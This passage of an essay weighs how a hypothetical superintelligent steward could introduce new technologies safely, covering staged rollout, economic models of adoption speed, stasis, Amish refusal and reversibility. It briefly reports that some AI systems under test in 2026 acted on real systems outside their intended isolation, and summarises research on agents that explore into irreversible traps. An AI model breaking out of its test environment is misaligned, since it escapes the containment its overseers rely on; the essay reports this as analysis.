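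The economist Joshua Gans makes a similar distinction for artificial intelligence in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He argues that laboratory tests can identify a technology's direct effects but not its "equilibrium" effects, which appear once people have adjusted to it and to each other. A social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test and still change behaviour widely when everyone uses it. In schools, AI that writes essays makes students harder to assess and may demotivate them. Over the years it could also give them new ways to learn, so a short trial could lead schools to reject something useful.

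Staged rollout does little to resolve the dilemma for harms whose full effect appears only when nearly everyone uses the technology, because by then the technology is entrenched.

### Whole regions as test sites

One response is to give a technology to everybody in one isolated place. On an island of a million people, every student could take the memory drug, every driver could have the new car, and the schools and insurers would adapt. A steward could keep this going for a generation. No human government could keep other new technologies out of a region for that long, and few would have the patience.

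Trying a technology on one island first can miss harms that spread through the atmosphere or ocean. It would not have worked for CFCs, because one island's emissions are too small to matter and do not stay there. A region's dependence on the rest of the world can also hide a harm. If a new technology leads the islanders to neglect farming, they can import food, but a whole planet could not.

Staged rollout also provides little statistical evidence about whether a technology makes societies collapse, because the steward has to count societies, not people. If 20 islands use the technology for a generation and none collapses, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of collapse is still about 14 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 islands without a collapse. Those islands would also have to differ as much as the societies that will later use the technology, or the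 results would apply only to the islands.

### How fast should adoption be?

Two economic models give opposite advice on staged rollout because they make different assumptions about how knowledge of harm arrives. In the first, from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), it arrives with time. Each of many sectors can use either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With probability *μ*, the new technology will one day turn out to have disastrous uses. Sectors that have adopted it then try to switch back, but some cannot.

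As long as no disaster happens, the planner becomes more optimistic. If the initial probability is *μ*₀ and a coming disaster arrives at a constant rate *λ*, then after *t* quiet years the probability is

$$\mu(t) = \frac{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{1-\mu_0+\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}$$

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with an initial probability of 20 per cent and an average wait of 20 years for a disaster that is coming. The probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and 3 per cent after 40. A sector should switch when

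$$\text{yearly gain} > \mu\lambda\eta \times \text{loss if it cannot switch back}$$

where *η* is the chance that it will be unable to switch back, which they set at one half. The sectors in which a disaster would do least damage should therefore go first. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, and it takes about 40 years to complete if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year.

If the technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. In the model, a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters less than avoiding an irreversible disaster. This result requires large damages. In sectors where damages are smaller than what the new technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

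The planner in this model knows the probability of a disaster and how quickly one would arrive, so it is deciding under risk, whereas Collingridge was worried about ignorance. The model also assumes a constant rate, which makes each year without a disaster equally strong evidence of safety. That assumption doesn't hold for DES. The daughters of women who took it could not have developed the cancer in their teens until more than a decade after the first prescriptions, so the early years without cases were not evidence of safety.

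Gans assumes that only use reveals harm. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology. Some invented numbers show what follows. Let full adoption be worth 1 per period and do damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, let the chance of this be 30 per cent, and let the planner value the second period at 90 per cent of the first. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of

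$$1 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.2$$

which looks like a reason to refuse. But the planner will then know whether the technology is harmful, and can abandon it if so. There is a 70 per cent chance that it will be able to continue safely, which is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The total is 0.43, so it should adopt at once, expecting to lose at first and to learn from it.

Everything changes if adoption is irreversible. With *x* as the share of first-period adoption and full adoption afterwards unless a harm appears, the expected value on the same numbers is

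$$(x+0.9)(1-4\mu) + 2.7\,\mu\,x(1-x)$$

At *μ* = 0.2, the best first-period share is about 69 per cent. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt fully, so the prospect of learning makes the planner more cautious. At *μ* = 0.26, the best share is about 47 per cent, whereas a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt at all. At *μ* = 0.3, no first-period share gives a positive value, so the planner should stay out.

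In Gans's model, when adoption is reversible, the best choice is always full adoption or none, never a small pilot. This is because Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm grows in proportion to use. If 10,000 out of 10 billion people used a technology, that chance would be one in a million. This is far too low for direct harms, since a harm that strikes one user in 1,000 would almost certainly show up among 10,000 people. The assumption is much more reasonable for harms that depend on total use. A steward should therefore use small pilots to look for direct harms. To learn anything about harms that depend on total use, it may have to expand adoption, which is acceptable only if it can retreat. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself calls for more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

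*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) treats knowledge as depending on both the scale of use and the time elapsed. Nobody can say in general whether a small, long trial reveals more than a large, short one. Even the two together may reveal less than a trial that is both large and long, because some side effects appear only after years of large-scale use. For example, a 50-year test of CFCs in one town combined with a one-year test across the world would not have revealed the damage to ozone.

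Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should control a firm that knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm. They prove that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two, recommended a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments. The newer result assumes that the technology is either good or bad and that nobody can reverse its expansion. It is relevant even to a steward that is both regulator and developer, because the parts of a large institution have their own aims, and a department that has spent 30 years on a technology resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's firm.

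### Trials that can end everything

Any new technology a steward tries might destroy it, however carefully it spaces the stages of a rollout. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a theorem about this danger for reinforcement learners, which are programs that choose actions and learn from the rewards that follow. An agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in any computable environment, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. They show that unless the true environment offers near-maximal reward forever, such an agent will, for any event, either make it happen or reach a point where it no longer can.

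If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome being incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world can normally get itself destroyed.

The proof turns on the agent's inability to give up on anything. Suppose it has tried some course of action ten times and means never to try it again. Everything it has seen is compatible with an environment in which the eleventh attempt brings the highest reward forever. An agent that must do well in every environment cannot ignore this one, so it tries again, and the same argument applies to the twelfth attempt and all later ones. If each attempt carries a probability of at least *ε* of destroying it, the chance that it survives *n* attempts is at most

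$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For *ε* = 1 per cent, this is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and below 1 per cent after 500. Roughly speaking, an agent that explores enough to be sure of finding the best policy everywhere will eventually fall into any trap that stays within its reach. It still counts as optimal after falling in, because the definition requires only that it do as well as possible from its current position.

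A steward need not be an agent of this kind. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never found out, and accepted that he might be missing something. A Bayesian agent, which weighs the likely value of an experiment against what it could lose, can make the same choice. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of a half, while another has given nothing so far but might begin to give 1 forever. The agent does well to try the second action at the start, but after that action has failed at the hundredth step, another attempt is no longer worth the lost reward, and the agent stops exploring. A cautious steward would stop in the same way, and might never discover a technology far better than what it has.

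Cohen and colleagues also describe an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from an experiment, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the actions. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. But it is only as safe as the mentor. People could mentor a steward well on technologies they have lived with for centuries, but they have no experience with its new inventions. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may have avoided a dangerous course of action only because it was complex and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger.

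Staged rollout is a form of caution, but it relies on small trials doing little damage. That assumption holds for a refrigerator but not for an engineered organism that can copy itself, because a single escaped copy may be enough to cause widespread harm. It may not hold for software either. In 2026, some AI systems under test acted on real computer systems outside the test, although their developers had meant to keep them isolated. A trial may therefore affect people who never joined it, and its planned size doesn't show how much harm it can do.

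### The people in the first stage

Someone has to use a new technology first, and van de Poel offers 16 conditions for making such an experiment on society acceptable, which he calls a first attempt. He derives them from four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Several describe staged rollout, requiring experimenters to monitor the effects, expand deliberately, contain the risks, avoid locking society into the technology, and be able and willing to stop. Another requires them to first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning, such as laboratory tests.

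He requires approval by a democratically legitimate body, along with protections for the minority, rather than the consent of every individual. A reactor or a chemical plant puts a whole population at risk, so requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto over everyone else. Nor can anyone give properly informed consent to unknown risks. The subjects must receive information, have influence over how the experiment proceeds, and be free to withdraw. Vulnerable people need extra protection or a particular benefit, and the hazards and benefits must be distributed fairly. If a harm is irreversible, the victims should receive compensation.

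A superintelligent steward could meet the technical conditions for staged rollout better than any government. The condition of democratic approval is harder to meet, because a steward with uncontested power could overrule any institution that refused. It could also be tempted to run the early stages on people who cannot easily object, even though they most need the protection.

Some of the conditions conflict. Letting people leave an isolated island may undermine containment. If the technology is an infectious organism or a heritable genetic change, anyone who leaves takes it with them, so the steward must either hold people against their will or let the technology spread. Relying on volunteers is the fairest way to run a first stage, but it causes a milder problem. People who volunteer for a brain implant are probably bolder than most, so their experience may be a poor guide to everyone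 else's.

The right to withdraw from a trial also gives little protection against delayed harm. A woman in a trial of DES could have consented and left whenever she liked, but her daughter, exposed before birth, could have done neither. Twenty years later, the steward could have offered the daughter only compensation and regular examinations.

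## What would it cost to stop innovating?

Even the most careful staged rollout has to expose somebody first. A steward that introduced nothing new would need no first group and would have no new technology's effects to misjudge. But people mean different things by stopping. In stasis, the steward deliberately halts all technological change for a very long time. In selective refusal, it keeps innovating but rejects particular technologies. It could also innovate until technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which no major technology is left to invent, and then stop.

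### Complete stasis

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* presents stasis as a way for an AI-run institution to protect its values. The institution's AI systems have to keep learning about a changing world, and what they learn might alter their goals or leave them unsure how to apply an old goal to a new situation. If nothing changed, they would have little to learn. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider stasis an extreme measure because they doubt that technological progress alone would shift an institution's values much.

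They are especially confident that an order could last for millions of years on Earth, because an order willing to give up growth and new technology could simply stagnate. Over billions of years, stagnation would be fatal, because the expanding Sun will eventually end life on Earth and moving elsewhere would take significant progress from today's technology. But a steward could halt innovation for 100 million years and still have time to develop spacecraft, as long as it was still able and willing to start again.

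Other deadlines are much closer. Soft Machines' *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, a blog post based on a university lecture, argues that people depend on technology to survive but cannot keep relying on the technology they have now. Its main example is the Haber-Bosch process, which uses energy from fossil fuels to turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser. Vaclav Smil estimates that more than half the world's population would starve without this fertiliser. If a steward halted technological change while farms still relied on fossil fuels, it would have to either keep warming the planet or let people go hungry.

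A steward that wanted stasis would first have to innovate until it had a set of technologies that could run indefinitely. It would need clean fertiliser, for instance, and an energy source that kept working if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the Sun for a few years. To be sure that the whole set was sustainable, it would also have to know the long-term effects of everything in it, and the prediction horn of the dilemma gives reason to doubt that it could.

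### Selective refusal among the Amish

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, are the best-known example of people who refuse technologies. Penn State Extension's *Working with Plain Sect Growers* puts the combined population of the Amish and conservative Mennonites, a related group, at around 411,000 people in 662 communities, an average of about 620 per community.

The Amish are far from technological stasis. According to *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), there are few technologies that all Amish rule out completely. Their churches mostly try to keep technology from making people independent of one another, which they see as its main danger. They often allow access to a technology but not ownership of it, so a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but not install them at home.

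When cars first appeared, the Amish noticed that drivers went shopping or sightseeing in other towns instead of visiting family and the sick on Sundays, according to Kevin Kelly's website, The Technium. They restricted cars to keep people close to home. Most groups also forbid electricity from public power lines but permit batteries, which Elizabethtown College describes as more local and easier to control. The rules differ from group to group. Some farmers may use a diesel engine to drive a threshing machine, as long as horses pull both across the field.

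The Amish have a rather good answer to the Collingridge dilemma. They watch what happens to outsiders who use a new technology first, which gives them the evidence that Collingridge thought would come too late. Each community can then decide before its own members depend on the technology.

A steward in charge of a whole civilisation has no outsiders to watch to see how a new technology turns out. It would have to let some region adopt the technology first, which is staged rollout again. The Amish can also use technology they refuse to own, such as modern hospitals and other people's cars, but a planet that refused modern medicine would have no modern hospitals to use.

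Refusal also takes continual work, because a permitted technology can make a forbidden one usable. Peaceful Societies, summarising research by Jameson Wetmore, gives the example of inverters, which convert battery current into the kind that household appliances use. That current could also power a television or a computer.

Disputes over whether to refuse a technology can also do harm. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* describes how a Mennonite leader, warned in 1907 that his church might split, agreed to a rule that banned telephones only for clergy. Mennonites had worried about what the telephone might do to their communities, and the dispute over it caused a major division among those in Ohio and Indiana.

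### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Tokugawa Japan (1603–1868) is the usual example of a state that gave up a weapon. Forethought, following Jared Diamond, writes that Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government took up firearms again, presumably because it feared a conflict with well-armed foreigners.

Some historians doubt that Japan ever gave up guns. Villagers kept many to protect their crops from wild animals, and armies had little reason to buy more during a long peace. If these historians are right, the shoguns controlled who could have guns and what for, but military use declined as much because of peace as because of any decision to give them up.

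On either account, Japan could neglect its guns only while nobody better armed was near. A steward with uncontested power would have no foreign rivals, except possibly alien civilisations. But a small group of its own citizens could secretly develop a forbidden weapon, which could have the same effect as the arrival of American warships in Japan in 1853.

### Innovating until nothing is left to invent

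Technological maturity would appeal to a steward. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that once society had reached maturity, no new invention could cause an upheaval. The steward would never again have to forecast the effects of a new technology.

But to get there, it would have to face the Collingridge dilemma for every technology on the way. Suppose that each new technology has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster from which the order cannot recover. The order then has a 90 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 technologies but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million. Waiting longer between technologies doesn't change these figures unless the steward uses the time to make each one safer. The steward could also invent technologies without using them, but it would then accumulate dangerous designs.

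The steward would also find it hard to tell when no major discoveries remained. Suppose that nobody has made one for 1,000 years. By the same rule of three that applies to pilot projects that cause no harm, major discoveries might still occur at a rate of up to 3 per 1,000 years, or 3,000 in the next million. A long gap might also mean only that researchers had stopped looking in the right places.

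Even real technological maturity would end only the surprises that come from new inventions. If mature technologies had slow effects or combined badly, people would still find out by living with them. Maturity is more useful as a reason to expect that people will one day need to make fewer difficult decisions.

### The benefits people would forgo

People die when a medicine is refused, just as they do when its rollout is slow. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated a much larger loss, the people who might have lived if civilisation had spread into space sooner. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ could live there at once. Each century of delay loses one such population, or more than ten trillion potential lives a second. If computers around those stars ran simulated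 minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas a catastrophe would waste all of it. For a future of a billion years, one percentage point of risk is worth as much as

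$$0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000{,}000 \text{ years of delay}$$

He therefore ranks safety far above speed, as far as a utilitarian who wants to maximise total well-being is concerned.

The same reasoning counts heavily against permanent stasis. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Ten million people living comfortably on one planet until the Sun destroyed it would meet the second condition, so on his view a steward that permanently stopped innovation would cause the kind of disaster it was trying to avoid.

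Many people will deny that it is a loss if somebody never comes to exist. Bostrom considers the "person-affecting" view, on which a choice is bad only if it is bad for people who exist or will exist anyway. People who hold this view should care more about speed, because present people may die of old age before the technology that could have saved them arrives. They may have the most reason to object to a 10,000-year pause, even though they care least about Bostrom's distant galaxies. The steward would have to weigh those deaths against the chance of killing everyone.

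### Dangers that continue while nothing changes

Stopping keeps whatever dangers already exist. Imagine a society with a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying itself each year. If it stops innovating and nothing else changes, its chance of surviving 1,000 years is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Now suppose it could develop a technology that carries a single 10 per cent risk of catastrophe but afterwards cuts the yearly risk to 0.001 per cent. Its chance of surviving 1,000 years would be

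$$0.9 \times 0.99999^{1000} \approx 0.89$$

For about the first century, the society that stopped would be more likely to survive. After that, the one that took the risk would have better odds, and its advantage would grow.

These results depend entirely on the assumed risks, and it is easy to reverse them:

| Assumed risks | Survives 1,000 years if it stops | Survives 1,000 years if it continues |
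|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year; one 10% risk cuts this to 0.001% | 37% | 89% |
| 0.1% a year; ten separate 10% risks are needed to cut this to 0.001% | 37% | 35% |
| 0.001% a year; one 10% risk cuts this to zero | 99% | 90% |

The comparison also depends on the period. In the last row, stopping is much safer over 1,000 years, but over a million years the society that stopped would have about 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving, compared with 90 per cent for the society that kept innovating. Even a very small constant risk is too high for an order meant to last millions of years.

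The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give this idea a general form. Their simplest model assumes that the yearly danger from human activity depends only on the level of technology, and never reaches zero. If *δ(t)* is the danger at time *t*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is

$$S = e^{-\int_0^\infty \delta(t)\,dt}$$

Humanity's chance of surviving forever is greater than zero only if the total danger over all future time is finite, which requires the yearly danger to fall towards zero fast enough. A society that stops innovating faces the same danger every year, so the total grows without limit. In one thought experiment, the world is repeatedly returned to its state in 1924. It might have been safer then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again each time, and after enough repetitions one of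 them would presumably end in catastrophe.

This does not show that technology will ever make the world safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that point and add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. In this version,

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that the planner allows, and the other symbols are constants. Let *α* be 1 and *β* be 2. If technology doubles and the planner halves *x*, people consume as much as before, but the danger changes by a factor of 2 × ¼, so it falls by half. If technology stands still, the only way to halve the danger is to cut consumption by about 30 per cent. Applied to permanent stasis, the formula implies that a society could survive forever only by becoming poorer without end.

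This result depends on *β* being larger than *α*, as the two economists assume. If *α* were 2 and *β* were 1.5, doubling technology at the same level of consumption would increase the danger by 41 per cent. The economists also assume that the planner makes the best possible trade-off, and they warn that serious and lasting policy mistakes could overturn the result. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the intuition behind such models is that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they "pivot to safety".

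Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the danger that comes from developing technologies rather than from having them. A stockpile of nuclear weapons is dangerous every year that it exists, but a risky experiment is dangerous only while someone performs it. Complete stagnation is the safest course against the danger from experiments. Speeding up or slowing down has no clear effect on it, since a society that will eventually perform every experiment may gain nothing by performing them later.

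Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) combine the two kinds of danger in the abstract of a newer version. They conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a less hopeful scenario, in which the yearly risk of extinction rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. Steady growth then adds the same amount of risk every year. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and rises by 0.01 percentage points each decade, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 0.25 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for a society that stopped at the start.

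A steward is in a different position from the societies these models describe. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, one commenter objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. The commenter argues that if countries solved that problem and understood the risks well, they could already have high consumption with very little danger.

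Most of the danger in the replayed century after 1924 came from rival states, a problem that a steward with uncontested power would already have solved. Such a steward might therefore start much nearer the bottom row of the table than the top. The remaining dangers would come more from its own experiments, and stopping would remove those.

### Enforcing a refusal

A steward can decide to stop its own research, but to end innovation it also has to stop everyone else's. Forethought thinks a dominant institution would need few resources to do this, since loyal AI systems could far outnumber the people they had to watch. Forethought suggests that the institution might need only enough surveillance to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival institution of similar strength, or leaving to colonise space.

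That might be enough to protect the steward's power. To enforce stasis, the steward would have to watch for every kind of invention, including accidental ones in a kitchen or a school laboratory. Selective refusal needs less surveillance, though how much less depends on the technology, since a reactor is much harder to hide than a set of instructions.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap procedures that a small group of ordinary people could use to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Whether a procedure counts depends partly on what defences exist, so the order in which people develop technologies can matter. But Nielsen suspects that some recipes may have no good defence. If there were an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth, an example he finds implausible, people could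 probably protect themselves only by suppressing the branches of science that lead to it.

Suppressing a branch of science means giving up its benefits. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". The knowledge needed to make a deadly virus overlaps heavily with that needed to make a vaccine. A steward that suppressed this knowledge would leave people less able to deal with viruses that evolved naturally.

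Surveillance will also make mistakes. Suppose that ten people in a population of 10 billion try to follow a forbidden recipe each year. If the steward stops 99.9 per cent of these attempts, one will succeed about every hundred years. If its system also wrongly flags one innocent person in 100,000 each year, it will accuse 100,000 innocent people a year to find ten guilty ones. A more capable steward would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but it would need to know more about everyone. Refusing a technology therefore leaves a small risk that lasts as long as the refusal.

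Stopping innovation also carries a political risk. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes Nora Belrose's fear that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban on advanced AI would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. The article is less pessimistic about bans, noting that regulation of nuclear power probably slowed American growth for 45 years while other industries kept innovating and nothing catastrophic happened. But that regulation covered large, visible plants in one country, and a ban on knowledge would require much closer control of what people read, say and try out at home.

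Belrose's objection is weaker against a steward that already has uncontested power, because the danger she describes is largely present. But enforcement would give the steward a permanent reason to keep watching, when it might otherwise have relaxed its control once its order was secure.

### Lost skills

People forget how to do things they have stopped doing. A steward would be better at remembering, since it could store every old design and copies of the AI engineers who understood it. Forethought expects digital storage to preserve information without errors for millions of years or more.

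The steward could not store a working industry so easily. Making an advanced computer chip takes machines that other machines made from very pure materials, and each of these machines and materials needs its own suppliers. If the steward closed all of this down, a stored engineer who woke up 50,000 years later would have to rebuild it in the right order. Japan could buy modern weapons abroad and learn from foreigners after 1853, but a steward of the whole planet would have nobody else to buy from or learn from.

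The steward could have its engineers rebuild old machines from time to time. That would preserve their skill at making known things, but not at dealing with something new. If an unfamiliar disease appeared after 10,000 years of stasis, nobody would have solved an unfamiliar problem in all that time, and the steward would have tested its methods for solving such problems only on historical cases.

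Stopping original research would also leave fewer people able to tell when the steward was wrong. Patterson could contradict Kehoe about lead because he was doing original research himself.

### Whether refusal escapes the dilemma

If a steward had imposed complete stasis in 1960, refrigerators would still contain CFCs, cars would still run on leaded petrol, builders would still install asbestos, and doctors would still prescribe DES to pregnant women. Nobody knew in 1960 what harm CFCs and DES were doing, so stopping innovation to avoid unknown effects would have made some of those effects permanent.

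It could respond by banning new devices while allowing research into the effects of old ones, but the two are hard to separate. Research that reveals a harm often needs new instruments, as Patterson's did, and may suggest new products.

Finding a harm would also be less useful in stasis, because the steward could replace a harmful technology only with one that already existed. It could have used alcohol instead of lead in petrol, but it might have had to replace CFCs in refrigerators with the toxic fluids used before them. Catalytic converters, which did much to end the use of lead in American petrol, would never have reached the market. Stasis therefore worsens the control problem in Collingridge's dilemma for every technology already in use.

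Refusing a single technology can have a similar result if people turn to something worse. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of campaigners against nuclear power. Growing economies needed energy, so where the campaigners succeeded, people burned more coal, though the campaigners had not set out to promote it. One reader of the article replies that public hostility also led to the strict regulation that makes nuclear plants so safe. That may be true, but it supports regulating a technology more than refusing it. The article concludes that progress and stopping both carry risks that somebody has to compare, not that progress is safer.

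Stasis can become entrenched, just like a technology. After a few centuries, a static society would have inspectors to prevent innovation, schools that taught why it was dangerous, and people who had arranged their lives on the assumption that nothing would change. Restarting innovation would threaten all of them. Since nobody has ever tried stasis on a whole planet, its effects over thousands of years are as uncertain as those of any invention. The steward might discover that stasis was slowly making people miserable only after it had become very hard to end.

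One precaution would be to stop for short periods and decide each time whether to extend the pause. Each decision could then draw on what people had learned since the last one. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* proposes this for AI development, starting with a one-month pause, and suggests that the approach could work more generally. A steward might use longer periods, perhaps 50 years for a technology with slow effects. But people can renew a ban out of habit, and the inspectors would be among those advising on whether to renew it. The steward would have to keep some people working on the case for ending the ban to make the decision a real one.

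### When waiting costs little

Refusing new technology looks best for a society that is already rich, secure and patient. Forethought points out that a society with advanced AI could be extremely wealthy, and that people who would gain little from more wealth find stability more attractive. If such a society had already cured most diseases, it could refuse a new technology without many people dying for lack of it, whereas a poor society might lose a great deal by refusing the same technology.

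How secure the order is matters even more. Suppose that the steward is considering a dangerous technology and could use a delay of *d* years to study it. Let *R* be the amount by which this study would reduce the chance of catastrophe, *h* the yearly risk from everything else, and *T* the number of years the future could last. As long as the risks are small, waiting is worthwhile by Bostrom's standard if

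$$R > \frac{d}{T} + hd$$

For a delay of 10,000 years and a future of a billion years, the first term on the right, the loss from starting late, is only 0.001 percentage points. That is negligible to a patient order. But if the yearly risk is 0.001 per cent, the second term is about 10 percentage points, so the study would have to remove a very large danger to justify the wait.

A safer order would lose much less by waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. If an order had eliminated every other danger, waiting 10,000 years would lower its chance of survival by at most about 1.2 percentage points. A steward that could survive asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions would lose even less. If it reduced the yearly risk to one in 100 million, the same delay would lower its chance of survival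 by about 0.01 percentage points, and even a modest improvement in its understanding of the technology would outweigh that.

But the steward gains *R* only if it learns something while it waits. In complete stasis it would learn nothing, and after 10,000 years it would face the same decision with the same information. The best case for refusal therefore supports continuing to study certain technologies while refusing to use them. A society that did this would have to tolerate researchers who worked on dangerous things, and people who died waiting for the results would have borne the harm of a delay that helped only those who came later.

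## Could every technology be kept reversible, and at what price?

A steward that refuses a technology avoids its harms but also loses its benefits. In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge (1980) proposed a way to keep most of the benefits. He gave up on predicting a technology's effects and looked for ways to control it even after it was widely used. A steward that followed him would expect some of its technologies to turn out badly and try to make sure it could withdraw any of them before they did much damage.

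### Collingridge's remedies

Collingridge calls a decision corrigible if people can quickly and cheaply discover a mistake in it and undo the damage, and if that damage is slight. (AI researchers use the word for an AI system that lets people correct it.) A decision can pass one part of this test and fail another. A refiner can stop adding lead to petrol within weeks, but proving the harm took decades. A badly designed bridge may show obvious faults on the first windy day, but the city still has to build another one.

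According to Croy, Collingridge equated corrigibility with controllability and flexibility. A system is controllable if its operators can respond quickly when something goes wrong and lose little in the meantime. Flexibility means keeping options open. Genus and Stirling also list insensitivity to error, which means that choosing a technology by mistake leaves people hardly worse off than the right choice would have.

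A town choosing a heating system could look for all of these. If every house has its own heater, the town can replace a faulty model house by house and change its policy one street at a time. If half the houses burn gas and half use electricity, the town keeps both options open. If the two cost about the same, choosing the more expensive one by mistake does little harm. A single boiler heating the whole town through buried pipes might be cheaper to run, but the town would lose most of these advantages.

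This is why Collingridge preferred small units, short lead times and low fixed costs. If nobody can say what it would cost to correct a mistake, he would choose the option that sinks the least money at the start. Suppose the central boiler costs 90 to build and 1 a year to run, while separate heaters cost 20 to install and 8 a year to run. Over 20 years the boiler is cheaper, at 110 compared with 180. But if the town has to abandon its choice after three years, it will have spent 93 on the boiler or 44 on the heaters. The total costs are equal after ten years, so the heaters are the better buy only if the town is likely to change its mind before then.

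### The hedging circle

Planners can easily persuade themselves that they need a large, inflexible system. They do this in Collingridge's hedging circle, where building for high growth in demand helps cause that growth.

Some invented numbers show how long lead times contribute to this. Let each unit of missing electricity cost society 5 a year, and each unit of idle capacity cost 1 a year. The planners must decide whether to build 20 extra units in case demand rises. If a power station takes ten years to build, a shortage will last ten years, so the two possible mistakes cost

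$$\text{shortage: } 20 \times 5 \times 10 = 1{,}000 \qquad\qquad \text{surplus: } 20 \times 1 \times 10 = 200$$

and the planners should build if the chance of a rise is greater than one in six. If a power station takes only one year to build, the shortage costs 100, and they should build only if the chance is greater than two in three. Slow construction therefore makes it look prudent to build too much. Consumers soon find uses for the spare power, so the planners never discover that it was spare.

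A steward could build different amounts of generating capacity in similar regions to test whether its forecasts help cause the growth in demand that they predict. If demand followed supply in each region, then they do. Some regions would have shortages during the test. The steward could also make a low forecast less dangerous by switching to small power stations that it could build in a year, or by helping people use less electricity.

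### What a steward could do

*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions can keep control of the AI systems they depend on, lists several ways to retain options. An institution can modify a system, switch providers, use a component that works with several systems, return to a lower-technology process, or end one application while keeping the underlying service running. A steward could prepare all of these options for every technology it approved.

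The steward could start by keeping rival technologies in use. Suppose a refrigerant turns out to be harmful, and the makers of its rival can double their output every year. If a tenth of the population already uses the rival, everyone can have it in a little over three years. If only one person in a thousand does, it takes ten. But keeping the larger group means that about a hundred times as many people have to live with what is probably a worse refrigerator. Since technologies tend to improve as more people adopt them, splitting the users also makes both products slightly worse. The rival must also lack whatever makes the first technology harmful. A second refrigerant that also released chlorine in the stratosphere would not have been a useful alternative.

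The steward would also need to preserve old skills and equipment. Croy's main example is teaching software in the 1990s. He compared expert systems, which make decisions for teachers, with decision support systems, which give teachers information and let them decide. He thought decision support was easier to correct because teachers can adapt to surprises, at least until computers match human judgement. This reason would no longer apply to a superintelligent steward's software, which would have surpassed human judgement. But a school could not easily switch the software off if its teachers had not marked an essay for 30 years. Teachers could stay in practice by working without it one day in ten, although their pupils might learn less on those days.

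Finally, the steward could refuse to approve anything without a tested way to withdraw it. De Jong (2025) writes in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* that flexibility often amounts to evaluating a technology from time to time, with little real ability to change it. A steward could do better by switching the technology off in one district for a month before each expansion to see what stopped working. It might find, for instance, that the district's ambulances had come to depend on a traffic system nobody considered essential.

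A successful drill with 10,000 users does not show that withdrawal would work with a billion, so the steward would have to repeat the drill as use grew. Withdrawal can also cause harm. If removing an implant kills one patient in 10,000, removing it from a billion people kills 100,000. The steward should then leave the implants in place unless they would do more harm than that.

### Croy's objection

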